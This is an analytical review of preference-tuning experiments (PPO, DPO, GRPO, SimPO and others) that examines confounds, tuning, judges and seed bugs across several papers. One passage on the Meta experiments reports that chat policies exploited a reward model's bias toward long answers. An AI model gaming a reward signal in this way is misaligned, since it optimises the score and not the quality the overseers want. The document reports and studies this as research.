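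Changing two of the three factors also changed something else. The larger reward models used a KL penalty of 0.0325, while the smaller ones used 0.05. The team had found that the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model tolerated lower penalties better, which gave it a reason to tune the penalty to each size. Comparing tuned setups is useful to a developer, but the +0.4 effect reflects size and penalty together. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a looser penalty helped with large reward models and hurt with small ones, so the missing combinations of size and penalty could matter. The mixture differs from UltraFeedback in content, but it is also about four times as large, so the reward model trains on it for more steps. More comparisons improved reward models in the earlier simulated-judge work, so content is more likely to blame, but this grid can't separate content from quantity.

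### Prompts that match the test

The results for training prompts were very different in a smaller experiment. The team trained PPO policies with each of the four reward models on each of three sets of 20,000 prompts: random UltraFeedback prompts, maths questions mined from several datasets, and prompts from the GSM8K training set. This is another full factorial design, with 12 cells, but the only outcome measured is performance on GSM8K.

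Training on GSM8K prompts gave significant improvements with both 70-billion-parameter reward models, and the best policy rose from the starting model's 46% to 62%. No policy in the larger factorial exceeded 58%, although each was trained on three times as many prompts. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, GSM8K prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts. The authors think this reward model generalises poorly to prompts unlike those it was trained on.

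The prompts can therefore help or harm depending on the reward model, and researchers who tried maths prompts with only the weakest one would have concluded that they do harm. This also helps explain why the remixed prompts had an average effect of exactly zero on GSM8K. Mined maths questions resemble the benchmark less closely than its own training set does, and they helped with only some of the reward models.

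### A check on Llama 3

To see whether the results held beyond Llama 2, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the Tülu 2 instruction data and repeated the main comparisons with the same hyperparameters. The overall scores were:

- after supervised fine-tuning: 61.3
- DPO: 64.1
- PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model: 64.9
- PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model: 65.8
- PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model and remixed prompts: 58.9

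The text lists "DPO performing better than PPO" among the trends that carried over, but PPO is ahead by 0.8 in the table. The wording is probably a slip, because the text also calls these trends similar to the earlier ones, in which PPO won. The table's category scores do average to its printed totals.

PPO's 0.8-point lead over DPO on the second model is close to its 0.7-point lead on Llama 2, but the gains are distributed differently. On the second model, instruction following rose by 5.6 points, which adds 0.9 to the overall score, slightly more than the whole lead, while truthfulness fell by 1.8. On Llama 2 with the same preference data, instruction following rose by 1.6 and truthfulness by 2.2. The similarity in the overall leads may therefore be a coincidence. Lambert reported in Interconnects that early attempts to use PPO on other base models had been less successful than on Llama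 2.

The last row is stranger because remixing the prompts lowered performance by 0.4 points on Llama 2 with a 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, but by 6.9 on Llama 3, where the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The paper reports only that mixed prompts did not improve performance. Either the effect of the prompts depends heavily on the base model or this one run went wrong, perhaps because the team kept settings chosen for Llama 2. Repeating the run with a second seed would have shown which explanation was right.

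### Ranking factors with unequal levels

Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference data quality matters most, followed by the algorithm, reward-model quality and targeted prompts. Lambert illustrates this order in the newsletter, where he reports that DPO on HH-RLHF added 1.3 points to the starting model, switching to UltraFeedback added 2.9, and switching to PPO added 1.2. In the paper's tables, the larger reward model then adds 0.6 and the remixed prompts lower the score by 0.4.

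This is a single path through the grid, and the size of each step depends on when it comes. Take the equal-sized versions of HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Changing the data first and the algorithm second credits 3.2 points to data and 1.2 to PPO. In the opposite order, PPO gets 0.1 and data 4.3. Both routes run from 57.8 to 62.2. (With single runs, part of the difference between 0.1 and 1.2 may be noise, which would make the order matter less than it seems.)

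The unequal number of levels is a bigger problem. The team tried 14 datasets but only two algorithms and two reward-model sizes, and a factor with more levels has more chances to include a very good or very bad one. If the effects of the datasets and algorithms were all drawn from the same bell curve, the expected gap between best and worst would be 1.13 standard deviations for the two algorithms and 3.41 for the 14 datasets. Data would look about three times as important as the algorithm even though a typical dataset and a typical algorithm mattered equally.

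A fairer comparison uses the average difference between two datasets picked at random instead of the gap between the best and worst. For the five datasets in the algorithm grid, averaged over DPO and PPO, the average difference is 2.8 points and the gap is 6.3. PPO's average lead over DPO is 0.7 points, so the ratio of the data effect to the algorithm effect falls from nine to four, and data still clearly has the largest effect. The evidence supports well the claim in Interconnects that variation between algorithms is normally smaller than variation between popular datasets, at least for the datasets and algorithms that people were using in 2024. The difference between two good synthetic datasets is smaller. For instance, the survey compared two ways of labelling the same pool of UltraFeedback responses, by GPT-4's single overall rating or by the average of its ratings on separate aspects.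 DPO scored 60.3 with the first and 61.0 with the second, a gain as large as PPO's average lead.

The order of the remaining three factors is much less certain. Reward-model size has an average effect of 0.4, smaller than the algorithm's, but this compares a switch between two algorithms with a fivefold change in size that came with a different KL penalty. Replacing UltraFeedback with the mixture changed the overall score by 1.0, more than the algorithm did. That effect could be labelled either "preference data" or "reward-model quality", because under PPO the preference data reach the policy only through the reward model. The ranking also treats a factor as unimportant when the new level failed to help, although a change that lowers the score by a point shows just as well that the choice matters.

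Prompts rank last only because of the ones used in the general experiment. Across the eight cells, they changed the overall score by half a point and didn't change GSM8K. But the paper's best GSM8K result came from changing the prompts to match the test, and the largest drop in the Llama 3 check also followed a change of prompts. The team changed the base model whenever it changed policy size, so the study can't show whether the algorithms rank in the same order at other sizes. Larger benchmarks have since examined this question.

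## Experiments that separate the training loss from the source of the responses

In the Allen Institute's grid of experiments, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. That lead combines the effects of at least three differences between the methods: the loss, PPO's separate reward model, and PPO's use of responses generated during training.

These factors can't form a complete two-by-two-by-two grid. Fresh responses have no labels yet, so training on them requires a reward model or some other automatic scorer. PPO's loss also assumes that a recent version of the policy wrote the responses, so there is no standard way to run it on a fixed dataset. Researchers can, however, go from DPO to PPO in steps:

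1. Let the starting policy write the responses, and have a reward model label them once.
2. Refresh the responses during training.
3. Replace the loss.

The effects of the three steps add up to the whole gap between DPO and PPO, and some of them could be negative.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, which generates and labels new pairs between rounds of training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept one loss and changed the source of the responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed the loss and the source separately while using the same scorer.

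| Comparison | Loss | Source of labels | Freshness of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: DPO and PPO | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Xu and colleagues: DPO and iterative DPO | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Xu and colleagues: iterative DPO and PPO | Changes | Same | Changes (every round or every batch) |
| Tang and colleagues: offline and online IPO | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Tang and colleagues: online data, shuffled and in order | Same | Same | Changes |
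| Lanchantin and colleagues: offline and online DPO | Same | Same | Changes |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: online DPO and GRPO | Changes | Same | Same |

### Refreshing the responses under one scorer

The last two rows come from a Meta team that started every run from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. One copy of the model generates responses while training updates another, and the team varied how many updates pass before the first copy is synchronised with the second. Online training synchronises them after every update, while offline training never does, so all its responses come from the starting model.

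A program checked the final answers to maths problems, and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored responses to chat prompts. GRPO used these scores as rewards. DPO used them to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one in maths, and the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one in chat. Even the offline DPO runs therefore used the same scoring methods as GRPO.

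The next table gives accuracy on two maths benchmarks and scores on two chat benchmarks. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard. (The paper also reports each chat benchmark under the other judge, but two of its tables disagree about which column is which.)

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
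| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points on Math500, 3.2 on NuminaMath, 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changed the same scores by −0.6, −0.8, −7.9 and +3.9. In maths, the loss has a small effect compared with the switch from offline to online training. The standard errors on Math500 are a little over 1 point, and they cover only the sampling of answers, not variation between training runs. In chat, the loss seems to matter, but which loss is better depends on the benchmark or its judge.

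The paper also concludes that occasional refreshing works about as well as refreshing after every update. In maths, synchronising every 100 updates was enough. On Arena-Hard, synchronising every 10 updates gave only 4.8 of the 12.2 points, while synchronising every 5 gave 11.6. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates made a full pass through the data, and training was unstable with synchronisation every 100 updates.

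The scorer can't explain these differences, because every run used the same one and the final evaluation didn't use it. The team did use its rewards to choose checkpoints, but normalised them for length because the scorer gave long answers higher rewards and the chat policies exploited this. The team tuned both methods to some extent, trying several group sizes for GRPO and raising a constant in the optimiser to stop DPO from diverging.

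The runs did not use equal compute, because online runs must keep generating responses and GRPO trains on a whole group of responses while DPO trains on a pair. To check whether the number of responses matters, Lanchantin and colleagues trained DPO on every correct–incorrect pair in a group and saw no substantial change. The number of distinct responses could still matter in the chat experiments, where 1,500 updates make about 47 passes over the prompts. If an offline run reuses its pairs, it trains on far fewer distinct responses than an online run, and the online run's greater variety could help regardless of when the policy trains on those responses.

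### The same responses in a different order

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that possibility with T5 models. Like Gao's team, they simulated the judge with a gold model, which had 11 billion parameters, while the policies had 770 million. The four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. All the main runs used the IPO loss. Offline runs trained the policy on pairs labelled by the gold model. Online runs trained it on its own responses, labelled by a proxy model that had learned from those same pairs.

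Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and usually did better at equal KL distance. Extra tuning of the online runs can't explain this, because they used a single configuration, while the offline results pool several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths. That configuration did, however, come partly from earlier work with extensive tuning on summarisation. The team treated KL distance as the budget and did not match compute. Comparisons at equal KL can mislead, but the peak win rate is the same whatever it is plotted against.

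For the shuffling test, the team saved every batch of responses and labels from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Keeping the batches in their original order reproduces the online run, because both runs start from the same policy and make the same updates. Shuffling the order changes only the timing and leaves the loss, responses and labels the same. It removed most of the online advantage on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, the shuffled run came close to the online one, so the variety of responses may account for much of the gain there.

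Of the studies in this group, this one isolates freshness most cleanly. It also fits the finding that occasional refreshing works, because performance fell only when the team shuffled more than a small amount.

Shuffling moves some of the policy's poor early responses to the end of training, which might itself hurt performance. If poor responses were the problem, training on good ones should fix it, so the team took pairs of responses from the final online policies, had the gold model label them, and trained offline on these pairs for 20,000 steps. The resulting policies were only slightly better than the SFT policy.

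A likely reason is that the loss depends only on the relative probability of two responses. Suppose the SFT policy would write each of two excellent answers once in a billion attempts. Making the first answer ten times as likely as the second can lower the loss while leaving nearly everything the policy writes unchanged. In these experiments, the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely during training. Offline training worked better when the responses resembled what the starting policy would write.

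The offline policies did learn to rank responses, as their loss trains them to do. Used as classifiers, they ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with about 50% or less for the online policies. The online policies still wrote better responses. Tang and colleagues also report that this gap in response quality persisted with a non-contrastive loss and with larger policies.

Xu and colleagues point to a second mechanism. DPO's loss does not penalize a shift in probability toward responses that have no preference labels, whereas PPO applies its KL penalty to whatever responses it samples and so penalizes that shift.

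### What GRPO and online DPO have in common

The choice of loss may still matter, even though GRPO and online DPO nearly tied in maths. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) analyses supervised, contrastive and reinforcement-learning methods on toy and full-scale problems. It singles out on-policy sampling and the use of a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of worse responses. The paper treats both as forms of mode-seeking, which concentrates probability on a few good responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data.

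GRPO and online DPO both have a negative gradient, unlike supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The Meta experiments did not include supervised fine-tuning alone on fresh responses, but adding a supervised term to online and semi-online DPO brought no benefit in maths.

### How much PPO's result depends on its implementation

Xu and colleagues found a larger difference between iterative DPO and PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF dialogue and scored it with a reward model not used in training. DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Training DPO on the model's own responses, labeled by a reward model, therefore closes about three-fifths of its gap with PPO. The rest comes from the loss, from PPO generating new responses more often, or from tuning. When GPT-4 compared PPO with iterative DPO on 100 prompts, it preferred PPO 36 times and iterative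 DPO 28 times and called the rest ties, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The team also built up its PPO implementation in stages. It added advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch to keep their size steady, and then increased the batch size from 64. In the last stage, it let the reference model slowly follow the policy, so the KL penalty no longer measures distance from a fixed point. The second column of results shows the share of introductory problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved with at least one of five programs. The third shows the share of CodeContests problems solved with at least one of 1,000 programs.

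| Method | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | – |

On APPS, basic PPO scores 16.2 points below iterative DPO and the full version scores 10.2 points above it, so which algorithm does better depends on the implementation. On dialogue, even basic PPO scores higher than iterative DPO. The team attributes the largest benefit to batch size, but in their table advantage normalisation adds more points on both coding columns shown here (20.1 against 4.2, and 7.7 against 4.2). They added the changes in only one order, so neither gain is a main effect.

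The team tuned DPO less than PPO. They swept its batch size and, in a separate check, its $\beta$, but report a single learning rate. On code, they trained DPO for one epoch, because its performance had got worse, and PPO for 16. These comparisons therefore do not separate the effect of the algorithm from the effects of tuning effort and compute.

Reward-model error can't explain the result on APPS, because test cases scored the programs for both methods. But some of the responses used to train iterative DPO didn't come from the policy. The team sampled five programs per problem, and when none passed, it used the dataset's correct solution as the preferred response. Lanchantin's team skipped such problems, and its online DPO performed about as well as GRPO. The dataset solutions may therefore explain the APPS result. This is untested, because the two studies also used different tasks and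 models, but it makes the APPS result weak evidence against the DPO loss itself.

PPO's effect on introductory APPS problems also varied with policy size. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, PPO scored 0.6 points lower at 7 billion parameters, 2.7 points higher at 13 billion, and 5.8 points higher at 34 billion.

### The reference model as a hidden fourth factor

Xu's team ran a two-by-two experiment on APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, varying the algorithm (DPO or PPO) and the reference model, which is also the starting policy. The reference was either the pretrained model or one fine-tuned on the task. Switching to the fine-tuned reference raised DPO's score from 0.24% to 12.8%, but PPO's only from 13.8% to 15.1%. PPO's lead therefore fell from 13.6 points to 2.3, mostly because DPO's score depends so heavily on its starting model.

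On the SafeRLHF dataset, fine-tuning the reference model on the safe responses raised DPO's rate of safe answers from 55.4% to 71.8%. PPO's rate stayed at about 99.5%, which left almost no room for improvement. Helpfulness scores rose by 2.6 for DPO and 2.8 for PPO. The team's conclusion that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to its reference model therefore holds for code and safety but not for helpfulness.

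Updating the reference during training also improved PPO in the ablation above, and online DPO's responses collapsed in length on maths when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed. An updated reference lets the policy move further from its starting point under the same $\beta$. An offline run has no newer writer to synchronise its reference with. In runs that update the reference along with the writer, part of the apparent benefit of fresh responses could therefore come from this looser constraint.

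### Crossing the algorithm with the data

The best data for one algorithm may not be the best for another. When Xu and colleagues removed SafeRLHF pairs in which both responses were unsafe, PPO's rate of safe answers fell from 99.5% to 92.6%, while DPO's rose from 71.8% to 80.8%. Helpfulness improved by about 4 points for both. However, the PPO and DPO baselines match runs that used different reference models, so the difference in safety results may not be due to the algorithm alone.

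In *Mixed Preference Optimization*, Gou and Nguyen (2024) trained models with DPO and PPO on easy, hard and complete sets of HH-RLHF data. After supervised fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote two responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored both. Pairs whose scores differed by more than 2 counted as easy. DPO scored 1.907 after training on the 20,000 easy pairs, 1.859 after training on all 80,000, and less on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. PPO, which used only the prompts, did best when trained on the complete set.

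The proposed explanation is that close pairs are often mislabelled and that their gradients partly cancel under DPO. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the same reward model labelled the pairs, selected the easy ones, provided the reward for PPO and produced the final scores. DPO on easy pairs therefore learned from the pairs that this model scored furthest apart, and PPO optimised the model's score directly. Gou and Nguyen also used GPT-4 and human judges, but only to compare their combined method with PPO.

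DPO's advantage on easy data is also only 0.048. Differences in set-up or between runs could easily be larger than that, since the paper's main results give DPO a score of 1.499 on the same dataset, 0.36 below the 1.859 for complete data. The 80,000 pairs meant more training than the 20,000, and a run on 20,000 random pairs would have shown whether difficulty or quantity was responsible. The comparison of DPO with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses either, because the loss changed too. DPO used pairs from the starting policy, while PPO used responses from the current one.

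The combined method trains DPO on the easy pairs, then runs PPO on the hard prompts with the DPO model as the reference. It scored 2.80, compared with 1.915 when the SFT model was the reference, so the choice of reference again made a large difference.

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest grid. It compares a new Chinese preference dataset, built from a catalogue of university subjects, with two existing ones, Huozi-RLHF and Chinese-DPO-Pairs. The results cover ten starting checkpoints (the appendix mentions twelve), which come from five base models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, each with two versions of supervised fine-tuning. With three datasets and two algorithms, this makes a full factorial design of 60 cells. The next table averages the paper's scores over the ten checkpoints on AlignBench, a Chinese test that a language model marks out of 10.

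| Preference data | DPO, GPT-4o judge | PPO, GPT-4o judge | DPO, DeepSeek-V3 judge | PPO, DeepSeek-V3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huozi-RLHF | 5.21 | 5.11 | 4.93 | 5.01 |
| Chinese-DPO-Pairs | 5.41 | 5.16 | 5.07 | 5.07 |
| TaP | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.25 | 5.20 |

DPO leads PPO by an average of 0.11 points under GPT-4o, and PPO leads by 0.01 under DeepSeek-V3. The team had used GPT-4o to choose the DPO checkpoints and, to save money, DeepSeek-V3 to choose the PPO checkpoints, so each algorithm did relatively better under the judge that had selected its checkpoints. Selection would produce this pattern even if the algorithms were equally good. Replacing Huozi-RLHF with TaP had a larger effect (0.54 points under GPT-4o and 0.26 under DeepSeek-V3), but TaP also has about 15 times as many comparisons.

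The team tried two KL penalties for PPO and one for DPO, and did not match compute. The loss, the labels and the freshness of the responses all changed together, so the grid can't isolate the effect of any of them. Still, it is surprising that PPO gained nothing visible from fresh responses when they helped so much in the Meta experiments. One possible reason is that PPO's labels were less accurate, which may have cancelled the gain from fresh responses. DPO learned directly from GPT-4's labels on the TaP data, while PPO relied on a reward model of 7 to 14 billion parameters trained to imitate those labels. An offline DPO run on the starting policy's own responses, labelled by PPO's reward model, would help to separate the effect of the labels from that of fresh responses.

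## Large benchmarks of many preference-tuning algorithms

There are now dozens of alternatives to PPO and DPO, and the papers that introduced them usually compared them with only a few other algorithms. Testing many at once is harder than testing two, because researchers must decide how much to tune each algorithm's settings, and because one algorithm out of twenty may come out well ahead by luck.

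### Seventeen algorithms at one model size

Ahmadian et al. (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that RLHF does not need much of PPO's machinery. They reported that variants of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that simply makes high-reward responses more likely, beat both PPO and DPO. To test this more widely, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. (The paper also gives the number as sixteen, and its table of win rates has 18 rows.)

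In every run, the policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already fine-tuned for its task, either TL;DR summarisation or HH-RLHF dialogue. A reward model of the same size scored the outputs for both tasks. For summaries, the team also tried a simple rule as the reward, combining ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, with a length penalty. The rule makes little sense for dialogue, so the team ran three of the four combinations of task and reward.

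Each algorithm received its own sweep over the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one setting specific to that algorithm, usually with three values each. That makes 27 configurations per combination of task and reward, or fewer than 1,500 runs in total. The sweep was evidently wider than the paper describes, since some winning configurations use a learning rate that isn't among the three listed.

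### Averaging over settings and picking the best one

Researchers can summarise such a sweep by each algorithm's average score or by its best score. The average estimates how well the algorithm does for someone who picks settings at random from the grid, and the best score estimates how well it does after 27 attempts at tuning. Suppose one algorithm scores 60 at all three learning rates, and another scores 40, 50 and 65. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher best score. The average also depends on which settings the researchers included, because adding a learning rate that works badly lowers every algorithm's average, especially if the algorithm is sensitive to learning rate.

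Spangher and colleagues report the best configuration, which is useful to a developer who intends to tune, but its score is partly luck. If all 27 configurations were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 4 points above the average. The team chose its runs by reward and ROUGE and then measured win rates separately, which removes the luck in scoring but not in training.

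The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Gemma judge preferred the trained policy to the SFT model, for seven of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| Best-of-$n$ cloning | 68% | 58% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Best-of-$n$ cloning trains the policy to imitate its own highest-scoring samples. The baseline in the second row is a running estimate of the expected reward, which the algorithm subtracts to reduce noise.

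With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of a little over 3 points, so the top few algorithms are too close to rank. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a true win rate $w$ would be measured as $0.7w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4w$, and a measured gap of 4 points would correspond to a true gap of 10.

The abstract lists IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms, but on dialogue it did no better than the SFT model. It scored 18 points lower on dialogue than on the other task, a difference of nearly four standard errors, so its 60% average over the two tasks doesn't reflect its performance on either.

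PPO scores 10 or 11 points below DPO, whereas the Allen Institute and Xu's team had found PPO ahead. But this benchmark uses an online version of DPO that collects new preferences during training, so PPO no longer has the advantage of fresh responses. The third PPO setting in the sweep was the sampling temperature, which controls how random its responses are. The sweep left out batch size and advantage normalisation, which Xu's team had found matter a great deal for PPO, so the algorithms may not be equally well tuned even though each got the same number of trials.

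### Eight algorithms at four sizes

Spangher's policies all had 2 billion parameters, so the benchmark can't show whether the ranking changes with size. In the March 2026 preprint *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with one shared codebase. The study's roughly 240 runs used about 235 GPU-hours in total.

Training used GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, and the main outcome is accuracy on its 1,319 test problems. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's own solutions. Four methods learned from preferences: DPO, IPO, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) and SimPO (simple preference optimization). KTO needs only single responses marked good or bad, and SimPO has no reference model. The other three methods, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, are versions of GRPO and train on newly generated responses. They differ in whether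 they weight and clip updates by token or by whole response.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
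| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

The ranking of the five methods that Li ran at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters almost exactly reverses at the larger size. SimPO goes from last to first, and supervised fine-tuning goes from first to last. Li calls this a complete inversion driven by model scale.

SGRPO, the best method at 1.5 billion parameters, has no results at 3 or 7 billion, because each reinforcement-learning run needed two GPUs. "Best at 7B" therefore means best of the five methods that don't generate fresh responses. SGRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO is also the basis for Li's estimate that online training is worth about 9 points. But GSPO and CISPO are online too, and they scored 9.5 and 43.9 points below DPO. (Both of those scores come from checkpoints after one pass through the data, while the main runs lasted three.)

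Clipping ranges might explain part of those failures. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the GSPO paper clipped the probability ratio when it fell more than 0.0003 below 1 or rose more than 0.0004 above it. Li uses limits of 0.2 on either side for CISPO, a range hundreds of times wider, but does not list the range for GSPO.

### The fourth cell of a two-by-two design

At 7 billion parameters, Li used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The main runs at smaller sizes updated every weight, so the reversal could come from LoRA instead of size. To separate the two, Li also trained 3-billion-parameter models with LoRA and presents the results as a two-by-two factorial.

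| GSM8K accuracy | Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.4 | Not run |
| All weights | DPO | 14.4 | Not run |
| All weights | SimPO | 6.9 | Not run |
| LoRA | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0 | 76.4 |
| LoRA | DPO | 16.0 | 83.9 |
| LoRA | SimPO | 6.9 | 85.8 |

This is a one-factor-at-a-time design because it has only three of the four cells. It shows that LoRA alone does not cause the reversal, since SimPO is still last at 3 billion parameters with LoRA. The ranking also changes between the two sizes when both use LoRA. But the design can't show whether the reversal would occur at 7 billion parameters if every weight were trained, because LoRA might restrain SimPO at that size in a way that makes no difference at 3 billion.

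Li acknowledges the gap but considers LoRA an unlikely explanation, because it had no detectable effect at 3 billion parameters. Here Li assumes that LoRA's effect doesn't depend on model size, which is awkward because the study's main finding is that the algorithm's effect depends on model size.

Li says the missing runs were infeasible on the available hardware, but they may have been possible. Training every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model with the usual optimiser takes roughly 120 gigabytes for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. The paper lists eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each and software that splits a model across them.

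In the 3-billion-parameter comparison, the LoRA runs scored exactly the same as the original full-training runs for both supervised fine-tuning (18.04%) and SimPO (6.90%), which is 238 and 91 correct answers out of 1,319. One such match could easily be a coincidence, but two out of three are suspicious. Li also lists the same running time for both training methods, 12 to 13 minutes, which is less than the 14 to 20 minutes for the 1.5-billion-parameter models. A mistake in the configuration or the records could explain this pattern, in which case the comparison can't be used to judge LoRA.

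### What changed along with model size

Li made the preference pairs by "model self-play" on the GSM8K problems but doesn't say, in the main text or the appendices, which model wrote the responses. If each policy wrote its own pairs, the data changed with model size. A stronger model makes fewer and subtler mistakes, so training on its rejected responses would have a different effect. If a single model wrote all the pairs, the data stayed the same but were closer to what one policy would write than to what the others would. Tang and colleagues found that offline training works better when the responses resemble what the starting policy would write. In either case, differences in the data or in how well they matched each policy could explain part of the effect of model size.

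The test prompt also varied with model size. It contained no worked examples for the 0.5-billion-parameter models and eight for those with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The description of the evaluation doesn't give the number for the 3-billion-parameter models. This may matter a lot, because worked examples show a model how to format its answer, and these models' failures were in formatting.

Li uses strict scoring for the headline results, so an answer counts only if it appears in the required format. Flexible scoring extracts a number from the response more leniently. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. The next table compares the two rules for single runs. Its 1.5-billion-parameter scores differ from the averages in the earlier table because Li later retrained those models.

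| Size | Scoring | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Strict | 31.2 | 54.7 | 51.2 | 43.4 |
| 1.5B | Flexible | – | 55.6 | 49.8 | 43.1 |
| 3B | Strict | 10.7 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 6.9 |
| 3B | Flexible | 62.9 | 44.3 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B | Strict | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 7B | Flexible | – | 80.3 | 85.0 | 81.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning and DPO raise accuracy under strict scoring but lower it under flexible scoring, by 19 and 20 points respectively. Li attributes DPO's gain of 67.9 points between 3 and 7 billion parameters to scale, but the gain is 42.1 points under flexible scoring, so more than a third of it depends on the answer format.

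SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters also depends on the scoring rule. Under flexible scoring it comes fourth of five, behind DPO (85.0), IPO (83.1) and KTO (82.5), and only 0.7 points ahead of supervised fine-tuning. Part of the reversal still holds under flexible scoring. SimPO trails supervised fine-tuning by 12.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 3.7 at 3 billion, then roughly matches it at 7 billion. DPO also trails supervised fine-tuning at the two smaller sizes and overtakes it at 7 billion. The data therefore suggest that preference methods improve relative to supervised fine-tuning as models grow, but not that SimPO becomes the best method for solving the problems.

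Flexible scoring has faults too. SimPO's policy scored 4.9 points lower under it than under the strict rule, which can happen when a response gives a correct answer in the right format and then continues with another number. Li discusses format as the likely cause of the inversion and suggests that training without a reference model encourages well-formatted answers.

### Repeated seeds that repeated the same run

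Li planned to run most settings with several seeds, but a bug in how the code passed the seed to the data loader gave every offline run the same example order. Runs that differed only in seed were therefore identical. For example, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% with all three seeds in the original experiments.

After finding the bug, Li retrained the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three working seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1%, with scores from 48.2% to 49.6%. SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, with scores from 36.9% to 41.1%. Each method's original score was higher than all three of its new ones. The original scores were therefore off by 2 points for DPO and nearly 5 for SimPO, despite a standard deviation of zero. The best and worst methods kept their ranks.

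The corrections at larger sizes were less thorough. At 3 billion parameters, only DPO has two seeds, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li gives their standard deviation as 2.01, but the usual formula for a sample, which divides by one less than the number of runs, gives 2.84. Retraining with seed 42 changed every method's score at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 3 billion the supposedly corrected seed-42 results for DPO and SimPO match the original ones to two decimal places, so they may be the original runs. Li also states that SimPO stays below the starting model at this size "regardless of seed", but reports only one seed for it.

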